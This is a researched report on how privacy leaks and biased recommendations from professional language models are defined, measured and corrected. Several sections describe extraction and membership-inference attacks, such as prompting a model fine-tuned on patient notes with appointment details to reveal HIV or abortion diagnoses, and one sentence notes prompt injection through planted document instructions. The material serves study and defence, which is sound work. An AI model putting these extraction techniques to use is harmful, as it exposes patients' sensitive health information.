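# Privacy Leaks and Discriminatory Recommendations from Language Models in Professional Use: Measurement and Mitigation

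## What counts as a leak or a discriminatory recommendation, and how outputs are labelled

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. Clinics use these models to draft notes from recorded consultations and to answer patients' questions. Employers use them to screen job applicants, and lenders use them to advise on loans. These uses give the models a great deal of personal information, and the outputs can affect how people are treated. Researchers have looked for two kinds of failure. One is an output that gives personal information to someone who should not have it. The other is a recommendation that differs between people who are alike except for race, sex, age, income or a similar attribute.

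Published rates of privacy leaks and discriminatory recommendations range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from choices researchers make before testing: what to count as a failure, what to compare it with, and how to label thousands of outputs.

### How a model is fitted to a profession

A domain language model is a language model adapted for one profession, such as medicine or recruitment. Developers sometimes train one from scratch on professional text, but more often they fine-tune a general model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of specialised examples. Both methods change the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Developers can also leave the parameters alone and supply professional material when the model is used. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up documents, such as a patient's earlier letters, and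 gives them to the model with the question. The simplest method is to put a written instruction before the user's request, perhaps with a few worked examples.

The way a model receives data affects which data it can expose. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) identifies risks in initial training, fine-tuning and text supplied at the time of use. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that medical fine-tuning sets typically include sensitive patient records. A model fine-tuned on these records can repeat parts of them long afterwards. A model that receives records only through retrieval does not store them in its parameters, but each new question may bring more of them into its input.

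Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers write cases, send them to a model and inspect the answers. Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, acknowledge that their tests leave out other parts of a working hospital system, such as access controls, filters and a clinician who reads the draft before signing it. They also planted a private fact about a third person in every transcript, so their leak rate measures how often the model leaks such a fact when one is present. The rate across ordinary consultations would also depend on how often patients mention such facts. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage recommendations, similarly warns that its figures would need reweighting by how common each kind of case is before anyone could apply them to a real department. Audits and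 incident reports from systems in use avoid this problem, but incident reports rarely record how many times nothing went wrong.

### Where leaked information comes from

Personal information can enter an output from the training data, from the prompt and any retrieved documents, or by inference from clues.

Leaks from training data depend on memorization, which occurs when a model retains specific training text or facts and can later reproduce them. For example, someone might type a patient's name and date of birth into a model trained on discharge letters and receive the diagnosis. Researchers define memorization in several competing ways. They also study membership inference, a weaker kind of exposure in which an outsider works out only that a given record was in the training set. Even this can reveal a diagnosis if the training set came from, say, an HIV clinic.

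A model can leak information from its prompt or from retrieved documents without having memorized it. A note-taking tool may copy a remark about a patient's brother into the patient's record, or an assistant with access to a shared document store may use one client's file to answer another client. Sometimes an attacker causes the leak by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read.

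In the third case, nobody has stated the information anywhere. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which language models deduced personal attributes with high precision from innocuous-looking text. A recruiter's assistant might conclude from a gap in a CV and a line about volunteering that an applicant has been ill. A subtler leak can occur when an assistant stores facts about its user, such as a pregnancy. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) examines whether an observer can tell from such an assistant's answer to a task whether a given fact was in the model's input. Even if the answer never mentions the pregnancy, its wording may shift enough to reveal it.

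These sources correspond to three of the five kinds of incident listed in the position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025). The other two are a company exposing the chats it stores, where the model plays no direct part, and automated search assembling scattered public facts about one person. Mireshghallah and Li also sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with training-data memorization or cryptographic protection of chats. Extraction from training data has therefore received by far the most research, but the amount of research doesn't indicate how often it happens in practice.

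### When a disclosure counts as a leak

A discharge letter exists to pass on sensitive facts, so an output is not a leak merely because it contains them. Most researchers now use the account that Nissenbaum (2004) gave in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, a paper about public surveillance. She argued that gathering and passing on information should fit the norms of the setting. Under this account, called contextual integrity, a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Five features describe any flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle").

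A family doctor can send a patient's diagnosis of depression, in confidence and for treatment, to the psychiatrist taking over the patient's care without violating the patient's privacy. Sending the same message to a colleague with no part in that care would violate it. A program that searches outputs for the word "depression" would give both messages the same label.

Studies of language models tend to simplify contextual integrity, which defines privacy as appropriate flow. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine works that invoke the theory in their position paper, *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, and judged that only one kept this definition. The rest measured something narrower, such as the release of sensitive details, the sharing of more than a task required, or a breach of a statute. They object even to the word "leakage", because it suggests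 that privacy means secrecy. Their criticism seems right as theory, but experimenters have to decide in advance which disclosures are wrong, and they usually do this by planting a fact that plainly does not belong in the output. In that practical sense, a privacy leak is an output that reveals personal information its reader should not receive in that setting.

Planting facts makes outputs easy to label but leaves out the hard cases. A parent's diabetes can belong in a patient's notes as a genetic risk, and in psychiatry a parent's mental illness often does too. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) observes that norms do not cover every possible flow of information. Where no norm applies, there may be no correct answer as to whether a disclosure was appropriate, so two careful reviewers could label the same note differently without either being wrong.

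Legal definitions are more precise and set different boundaries. In the United States, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance statute, protects individually identifiable health information. The rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process health transactions, and providers who conduct certain transactions electronically, according to *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, a page from HHS, the federal health department. It also applies to firms that handle the data on their behalf, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). These organisations can share records for treatment, payment and routine operations without the patient's authorisation. The rule stops applying once the data no longer identify anyone, which an organisation can establish by removing 18 listed identifiers or by having an expert document that the risk of identification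 is very small. Much health information, including what people's own wearable devices record, is not covered because no organisation subject to the rule holds it.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much wider, protecting any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with extra safeguards for categories such as health and ethnic origin. The law is under revision. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had settled their position on simplifying these rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

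Neither statute determines what information a reader should receive in a given setting. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing someone on a train, which may be legal but still violate that person's privacy.

### What makes a recommendation discriminatory

A recommendation is discriminatory when it puts people at a disadvantage because of a personal attribute that does not justify the difference. A pattern of recommendations is also called discriminatory when it leaves one group worse off without adequate reason, even if the same rule applied to everyone. American law calls these disparate treatment and disparate impact, and European law calls them direct and indirect discrimination. For the second kind, courts generally ask whether the rule is sufficiently justified, so an unequal result alone does not establish discrimination. Discrimination law covers a fixed list of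 attributes, which usually does not include income, although many experiments vary it.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites as background a well-known health algorithm that allocated extra care using patients' past costs as a stand-in for their needs. The algorithm gave Black patients lower priority than equally ill white patients. An algorithm can do this without any information about race if hospitals have spent less on one group.

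Experimenters mostly look for different treatment with a paired test, in which they give the model two cases identical except for one personal attribute and compare the answers. McCalla and colleagues, who apply the method to psychiatric diagnosis, tie it to counterfactual fairness, under which the answer to a case should stay the same if the person's demographic attributes had been different. A paired test can miss unequal outcomes. A hiring model that marks down every career break will give the same score to a man and a woman with matching applications, but may still reject more women because more women have taken such breaks. Comparing outcomes among real applicants would reveal that, but real applicants also differ in their qualifications, so the researcher has to separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the penalty for career breaks.

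A model can also treat groups differently before it makes a decision. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that take actions, measures whether a model requests more evidence about some groups than about others before deciding the same case.

In medicine, "same case, same answer" is too strict a rule because the right recommendation can depend on a patient's sex or age. A doctor can rightly order a pregnancy test before prescribing the acne drug isotretinoin to a young woman but not to a young man, since the drug causes birth defects. A new headache at 75 calls for a check for inflamed arteries that would be pointless at 20. Researchers therefore need to separate differences that medicine supports from those it does not, preferably before they see any results, because a plausible rationale is easy to find afterwards. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does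 this with a register that specifies, for particular attributes and clinical tasks, which direction of difference a clinician could defend.

The register does not settle every difficult case. Often two treatments are both acceptable, such as a weaker and a stronger painkiller, so prescribing either one is not an error. If men get the stronger one every time both are acceptable, patients are still being treated differently by sex, and a study that scored only clinical mistakes would miss this.

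### Flip rate and net gap

Two numbers summarise most paired tests, and they can disagree sharply. Suppose a researcher gives a model ten pairs of emergency patients, a man and a woman in each pair with identical symptoms, and asks whether to admit them. The model gives these answers:

| Answer | Pairs | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Admit only the man | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Admit only the woman | 3 | 0 | 3 |
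| Admit both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Admit neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes, whichever group benefits. Here it is six in ten. The net gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable answers. Here it is zero, because the model admits five men and five women.

If the model instead admits only the man in two pairs, both patients in two, and neither in six, the flip rate drops to 20%, but the net gap rises to 20 percentage points because the model admits four men in ten and two women in ten. The impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, is 0.5. If *a* pairs favour one group and *b* pairs favour the other out of *n*, the flip rate is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and the net gap is (*a* − *b*)/*n*. The gap can never exceed the flip rate, but it can be much smaller, or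 even zero, when the flip rate is high.

A gap of zero does not prove that the model is unbiased either. The six flips in the table could be random, or the model could favour men with chest pain and women with abdominal pain, two biases that cancel in the total. Telling these apart requires running the same case repeatedly or breaking the results down by type of case.

Studies also count flips differently. *EQUITRIAGE* counts any change in triage level, and separately reports which sex the changes disadvantage. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) counts candidates who move onto or off the shortlist, as a share of all candidates, so it leaves out large drops in rank among people who were never near the shortlist. *AgentFairBench* compares six demographic groups and prefers a pairwise flip rate, because a test that requires all the versions to agree has more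 chances to fail by accident. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that flip rates also miss shifts in probability that leave the model's most likely answer unchanged, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of answering yes when the patient's sex changes.

### What a rate is compared with

A flip rate of 15% or a leak rate of 10% means little without a baseline. The common ones answer different questions.

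| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, run again | How often the answer changes when nothing has changed |
| The same prompt, harmlessly reworded | Whether the personal attribute matters more than any other small edit |
| The same model without a safeguard | What the safeguard achieved |
| A general-purpose model | Whether the specialised model does better or worse than an ordinary one |
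| Human decisions on the same cases | Whether the model would improve on current practice |
| People absent from the training data | Whether a correct statement about someone reflects memorization or a good guess |

The last row matters for extraction tests. If a model names the right diagnosis for 30% of the patients in its training data and for 28% of similar patients outside it, nearly all its correct answers reflect which diagnoses are common. The comparison with human decisions also needs care, because doctors and recruiters have biases, and a model that matches their decisions may have reproduced those biases.

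The first two rows are easy to neglect. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented clinical cases ten times each, unchanged, and compared every run with every other. The model's action differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The figure was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Reducing the randomness makes answers more consistent, though one model accessed through an outside provider still gave inconsistent answers at the lowest setting.

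Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. A study that reported only the first rate would appear to have found substantial gender bias. The same method did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so controlling for paraphrasing does not hide every effect.

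A model can be unfair even when its flip rate is near the baseline, as Bellibatlu and colleagues show with a short derivation. Let *p* be the probability that the model recommends admission for one version of a case and *q* the probability for the other. Two runs of the first version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The baseline is the average of these two figures, and the expected flip rate between the versions is that average plus (*p* − *q*)². With *p* at 10% and *q* at 20%, the baseline is 25% and the expected flip rate is 26%. The model is twice as likely to recommend admission for one patient as for the other, yet the flip rate exceeds the baseline by only one point, while the net gap is ten points. A test of direction is therefore usually more informative than a count of flips.

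### How researchers label outputs

A paired test is easy to score if the model must choose from a short list. McCalla and colleagues, for example, told their models to return only a diagnosis. Leaks usually appear in free text, which a person or a program has to read.

Exact matching is the method that requires the least work. The researcher searches the output for a known string, such as a planted identity number. A match on a long, unusual string is almost certainly a real leak. The method misses paraphrases, partial disclosures and anything the model inferred, and a search for a common first name will produce false alarms.

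Entity detection uses software that recognises names, places, dates and similar items without being given a list of them in advance. It will catch an unexpected name, but it will also flag the treating doctor's name, which belongs in the note, and it can miss "his former team supervisor", which may identify someone just as well. *Privacy Guard* argues that removing named entities no longer guarantees privacy, because a model can infer attributes from the remaining text. Entity detection has the same limit when used to find leaks.

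Embedding similarity measures meaning more closely. Software converts each sentence of the output, and a description of the private topic, into lists of numbers, then flags sentences whose numbers are close enough to the description's. This catches many paraphrases, but it can also flag sentences that share a topic without disclosing the private information, such as one about the patient's own hobbies when the query is about a friend's. The result also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. Chim and colleagues combined this method with entity detection and had one annotator check samples, who found that 86% of the flagged cases were real leaks. They estimated that the detector caught 84% of all leaks.

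An LLM judge is a language model that labels other models' outputs. Researchers can give it the recipient, the purpose and the relevant norm, which the simpler methods do not take into account, but its errors are harder to predict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge monitoring a commercial system that handled customer transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. These were not privacy leaks, but the case shows that a batch may contain defects even when a judge flags none.

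Researchers check other labelling methods against human review. This review is slow, reviewers tire, and in specialised fields they need to know the profession's norms. A study with one reviewer cannot measure how often a second would disagree, which matters most for borderline disclosures where the norms are unsettled.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

If researchers know how often a detector errs, they can correct the rate it produces. They need two figures, both from a sample that people have labelled by hand. Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of clean outputs that it leaves alone. The observed rate then mixes real leaks with false alarms:

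observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models. If a hypothetical detector with 84% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10% of outputs, the true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.79, about 6.3%. Among 1,000 outputs, about 63 would be real leaks. The detector would catch 53 of them and also flag 47 of the 937 clean outputs, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms.

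The direction of the error depends on how common leaks are. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the invented detector, the switch from overstating to understating occurs at a true rate of about 24%. A raw rate of 2% would be inconsistent with the detector's specificity, because false alarms alone should produce more than that. A true rate of 90% would show up as about 76%.

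When leak rates are low, the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity. If the invented detector's specificity were 97%, the corrected rate would be 8.6%; at 90% it would be zero. If the researchers had estimated the 95% from 100 clean outputs, the plausible range for specificity would run from roughly 89% to 98%, and the corrected leak rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, cannot replace specificity in the formula because it changes with how common leaks are in the sample.

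The correction also fails if the detector is poor. The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measures how much better the detector is than random labelling. As it approaches zero, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. The judge that flagged nothing in *Catching One in Five* is an extreme case, because the formula then returns zero or a negative number, whatever the reviewers found.

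*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between models can also go wrong when researchers measure a judge's errors on one model's answers and reuse the figures for another's. On a set of biology questions, one judge's value for that denominator was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Reusing the figures can make the worse model appear better, with apparently high confidence. Tests of privacy safeguards are open to the same error. A safeguard that turns names into vague descriptions may reduce the leaks or only make them harder for the detector to find. A researcher who measured the detector's sensitivity only before adding the safeguard could not tell which had happened.

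## Extraction tests on models trained on patient records

An extraction test checks whether a model can complete a record from its training data. The tester supplies something an outsider might know about a patient, such as a name and date of birth, lets the model continue the text, and compares the result with the patient's real record. The main difficulty is telling whether the model recalled the record or guessed well.

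The usual definition of extractable text comes from work by Carlini and colleagues on general-purpose models, and *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies it to health records. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prompt *p* of *k* tokens (words or pieces of words) and a continuation *s*. The continuation is extractable if the model produces *s* when it is given *p* and always chooses the most probable next token. This definition counts every exact copy, including stock phrases such as "negative for chest pain", and misses an HIV diagnosis that the model rewords.

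### Early tests with names and diagnoses

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, asked whether a hospital could safely share a model trained on notes that still contained names. They used MIMIC-III, a research database of de-identified intensive-care records, and replaced the removed names with invented ones. They trained BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences, on these notes. They gave it sentences of the form "Mr. [name] is a patient with ___" for 27,906 patients and ranked possible conditions by how well each fitted the blank.

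They scored the rankings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen condition the patient has above a randomly chosen condition the patient does not have, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When a test concerns a single condition, AUROC compares a patient who has it with a patient who does not.

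The standard version of BERT scored 0.61 on diagnosis codes, while ranking the same codes by how common they were, with no information about the patient, scored 0.93. Lehman and colleagues also trained a version only on artificial sentences pairing each name with a diagnosis, and even that version reached only 0.78 on a list of conditions where the frequency ranking again scored 0.93. A patient's last name appeared in just 0.3% of sentences in the original notes, so BERT had little chance to connect names with illnesses. Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models, and models that write text from left to right, might memorize more, and today's chat models are larger and write from left to right.

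### Completing a note from its opening

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave text-generating models the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training document and counted how often the continuation contained a run of 30 tokens identical to the original. Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on MIMIC-III, reproduced such a run for 15.3% of the MIMIC-III notes tested. Llama 2, the general model on which Me-LLaMA is based, did so for 0.1%.

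They also fine-tuned two models on 10,000 identifiable inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. The results for one of them, Llama-3-Instruct, depended heavily on how much of the record they supplied:

| Length of opening supplied | Copying before fine-tuning | Copying after fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% | 17.3% |
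| 300 tokens | 4.2% | 23.8% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

Even a model that had not been trained on these records matched 30 tokens in a row in 7.2% of cases when given a long opening, because clinical notes are predictable. Some of the remaining 21 points come from the hospital's stock phrases rather than private information. The model learns these phrases during fine-tuning, so comparing it with the same model before fine-tuning counts them as memorization. Comparing against notes from other patients at the same hospital would remove most of them.

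In the 10,000 continuations, Li and colleagues found 3,192 pieces of protected health information that matched the source records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The total is not the number of patients exposed, because the names can include doctors' names and a model can guess some ages. A manual review of 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original notes found another 98 sensitive details outside the standard categories, including histories of alcohol or drug use and remarks about family members. It also found 30 identifiers that the automatic detector had missed, although 23 of those gave only the patient's sex.

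In the other fine-tuned model, Med-Llama-3, copying rose substantially by the third or fourth epoch (pass through the training data), well before diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh. The copying rate was 7.5% at the seventh epoch and 11.6% at the tenth, so stopping training when the model was most accurate would have avoided only about a third of the copying seen at the end.

Li and colleagues also report that up to 87% of memorized content from clinical guidelines survived later fine-tuning, when the prompts were the first 500 tokens of a text. For research abstracts, 50% to 76% survived. Neither collection contains patient records, so these results show that memorized text can persist, but they don't measure how long a patient's details do.

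### From public facts to an appointment reminder

Few outsiders have the first 500 tokens of someone's medical note. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) instead defined increasing levels of knowledge that different people might plausibly have about a patient, from what an acquaintance knows to what someone with part of a leaked note knows.

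Ronaghi and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba with about 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 identifiable notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes totaled about a billion tokens, and training made three passes over them. To study the people whom a leak would hurt most, the researchers chose patients whose records included at least one of depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion.

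For each step on the ladder, the model wrote a note about the patient. Ronaghi and colleagues measured the share of each generated note made up of runs of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in that patient's training notes. This share averaged 4.8% with only public facts and 85.6% with appointment details and the opening sections of the latest note. They also checked whether the generated note disclosed each diagnosis. For this test, they removed from the medication list any drugs that would reveal the diagnosis and excluded patients whose supplied note sections mentioned it. The table gives the AUROC for patients in the training data.

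| What the outsider knows | Who might know it | Abortion | HIV | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | An acquaintance | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Those facts, the name and some medications | A pharmacist or carer | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice | Billing staff or someone in the household | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
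| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with a leaked piece of the note | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Appointment details, reason and account of the illness | Someone with a longer leaked piece | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Adding the appointment details to the prompt increased both copying and disclosure the most, though these details contain no medical information beyond the fact of a visit. With these alone, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied run. Those notes drew on an average of 2.8 different notes from the patient's history, although the prompt described only the latest appointment.

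Part of the jump may come from a change in the prompt's format. For the first three steps, Ronaghi and colleagues listed the facts and added "patient note:". From the appointment step onwards, they reproduced the opening of a real note, up to the start of its next section. An outsider with an appointment reminder would have the same facts but might not know how the practice lays out its notes.

The test to separate memorization from inference used 400 patients for each diagnosis. Half were in the training data and half were not, and about half of each group had the diagnosis. The groups were matched on age, sex and number of notes. The mean AUROC was at most 0.024 higher for patients in the training data with public facts, names or medications, but 0.223 higher with appointment details. With appointment details, the differences were 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, which puts the scores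 for patients outside the training data at about 0.62 and 0.50. The matching for HIV was imperfect because the HIV-positive patients in the two groups had noticeably different sex ratios. Even so, a difference this large is strong evidence that the model had retained facts about individual patients.

The model did not reveal every diagnosis this well. Its AUROC for depression at the appointment step was 0.58, which was too close to 0.5 to distinguish from guessing.

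### How much of the copied text was private

At the appointment step, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. In the section where doctors go through symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. The patient-history sections held mostly real clinical detail.

Ronaghi and colleagues also searched the whole training set for each copied passage. They found 45% of the passages in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Someone who receives such a passage learns almost nothing about the person named in the prompt. The 95.9% figure therefore measures how often the model copied something, but much less of the copied text would be useful to an intruder.

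Diagnoses needed a different check because the model could express them in many ways. Ronaghi and colleagues used GPT-5 as an LLM judge, then had a person label 300 of the same outputs without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 85%. The judge missed no disclosures, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it counted symptoms as proof of a diagnosis. A reviewer then checked all 1,084 positive verdicts that depended on symptoms alone and reversed 890 of them. The published scores include these corrections.

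### What an AUROC of 0.82 means for HIV

The AUROC figures exclude patients whose generated notes gave no clear answer about the diagnosis. For HIV at the appointment step, that left 62 of the 200 patients in the training group, 49 of whom had HIV.

The judge gave each note only a yes or a no, so AUROC is the average of the share of patients with the condition whom the model identifies and the share of patients without it whom the model clears. The published figures for HIV imply that the model correctly attributed it to 31 of the 49 patients who had it (63%) and cleared all 13 who did not (100%). The average of these rates gives an AUROC of 82%.

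About 91 of the full 200 patients had HIV, and the model disclosed it for roughly a third of them. It correctly disclosed an abortion for 58 of the approximately 101 patients who had had one, or 57%. These are serious leak rates for a model given only appointment details, but they are lower than a reader might expect from scores of 0.82 and 0.91.

### Why high precision may not carry over to a clinic

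When the model attributed HIV to someone at the appointment step, it was right every time, and for abortion it was right 98% of the time. This precision depends on how common the condition is in the group being tested. HIV affected 45.5% of the test group but 0.99% of the patients in the training data. For abortion, the figures were 50.5% and 7.79%.

Suppose a model discloses a condition for 40% of the people who have it and wrongly attributes it to 1% of those who do not, and an intruder asks the model about 10,000 people.

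| | Half have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---:|---:|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct disclosures | 2,000 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False disclosures | 50 | 99 |
| Precision | 98% | 29% |

The model behaves identically in both columns. In the right-hand column, healthy people so outnumber the others that even a 1% error rate produces more false disclosures than true ones. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *P* the share of people with the condition, then

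precision = *dP* / (*dP* + *f*(1 − *P*))

Ronaghi and colleagues' results imply no false disclosures among about 109 patients without HIV, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 3%. At 3%, with the observed detection rate of about a third, precision would be around 10% in a group where 1% have HIV.

However, an intruder rarely asks about people at random. A relative who has seen an unfamiliar pill bottle, or an employer who has heard a rumour, already has some reason to suspect the diagnosis. Among people under suspicion, the share who have it may be well above 1%, and precision would then be closer to the values in the left-hand column. A false disclosure can also harm the person it names, since the intruder cannot easily check it.

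### Models of coded records

Some medical models learn from structured records, which list codes for diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital stays in chronological order. Given the first part of a patient's history, these models predict the codes that follow rather than writing prose.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests. The researchers ran them on EHRMamba2, which they had trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer and larger relative of MIMIC-III. They removed from each prompt the codes that directly named the sensitive condition, then checked whether the model predicted it. With demographic details alone, AUROC was 0.55 for infectious diseases, 0.62 for substance abuse and 0.60 for mental health. With the first 50 codes from the patient's record, the scores rose to between 0.72 and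 0.75.

Better predictions from longer histories do not by themselves show memorization. In one case, the prompt contained a very low count of a certain immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also have suspected. In another, the prompt described little more than a 48-year-old who had had falls, yet 31% of the model's predicted histories included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested such cases by changing only the patient's age. If a prediction depends on one exact age, the model may be recalling a particular person. In the two cases they describe in detail, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which points to a general pattern. The test is only a rough guide because age is medically relevant. For instance, the predicted risk of alcohol abuse fell for older patients, which could reflect a real trend in the data.

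Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues trained small models, built to the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, on the coded histories of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (November 2026), they compared patients inside and outside the training data. They first asked a model to reconstruct 100 codes from the middle of a history. Its accuracy rose for both groups when it had more of the preceding history. Even with the longest prompts, accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for patients in the training data than for those outside it.

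They then tested whether the model would reveal depression diagnoses, giving it the shortest opening of each patient's history that distinguished it from every other in the training set. The most accurate version of the model predicted depression in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data who had the diagnosis, and in 16.8% for similar patients outside the training data. The test could miss some memorization because the openings were deliberately short, and in about a third of the patients the diagnosis first appeared more than 1,000 codes into the history, often too late for the test to reach.

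Stibbe and colleagues' most sensitive test used canaries, artificial items that researchers plant in training data. They trained a second model on the same histories after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each one. The label is unrelated to the patient's health, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. For patients in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the point of best performance, while it stayed at about 0.50 for other patients.

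The model trained on the full-size dataset had therefore retained something about its patients, but too little about any one of them to disclose it reliably. It assigned a probability above 55% to the correct label for 30,529 patients and to the wrong label for 22,311. Only two patients had a label with a probability above 75%, and one of those labels was wrong. When Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly, so the test can detect strong memorization.

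### Membership inference

An attacker can test whether a record was in the training data by checking how much probability the model assigns to it, since a model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested a membership inference attack on Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' coded records. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 from its evaluation data. The attack's AUROC was 0.54. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 100 of the evaluation pairs as training data, it flagged 146 of the training pairs, compared with the 100 expected from random guessing.

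An outsider is unlikely to have the exact wording of a training question, so Nemecek and colleagues repeated the attack with paraphrases. The AUROC was 0.54, the same as with the original wording. This suggests that the signal does not depend on verbatim copying, but the signal could also reflect some other difference between the training and evaluation data. They call the study a work in progress, and its results are of little practical use to an attacker.

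Tonekaboni and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between patients in their model's training data and patients outside it. Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, reports near-chance results for two models that choose among listed answers about a patient's record. The smaller model can still write text, but it reproduced none of 300 training notes verbatim.

### Why the results differ

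Ronaghi and colleagues and Tonekaboni and colleagues both found that their models did little better than chance when the tester supplied only demographic facts. The studies disagree when the tester supplies details that single out one patient, and several differences between the studies could explain this.

One factor in extraction tests is whether the training data contained names. In identifiable notes, a name, date of birth and visit date appear together at the top of a patient's record, and a model can learn what usually follows them. De-identified records lack these details, but a model can still copy from them. Me-LLaMA, for example, reproduced passages from MIMIC-III, which is de-identified. De-identification mainly makes it harder to ask about a named person and to connect the copied text with a patient, unless the text contains details distinctive enough to identify them.

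The form of the data also affects how strongly a match suggests memorization. A doctor's account of an illness contains many arbitrary choices of wording, so an exact copy of a long passage is unlikely to be a coincidence. Coded histories follow treatment routines much more closely. When Tonekaboni and colleagues examined the histories their model had reconstructed best, they found mostly routine laboratory tests, often with normal results, which a model can predict without having memorized any patient's record.

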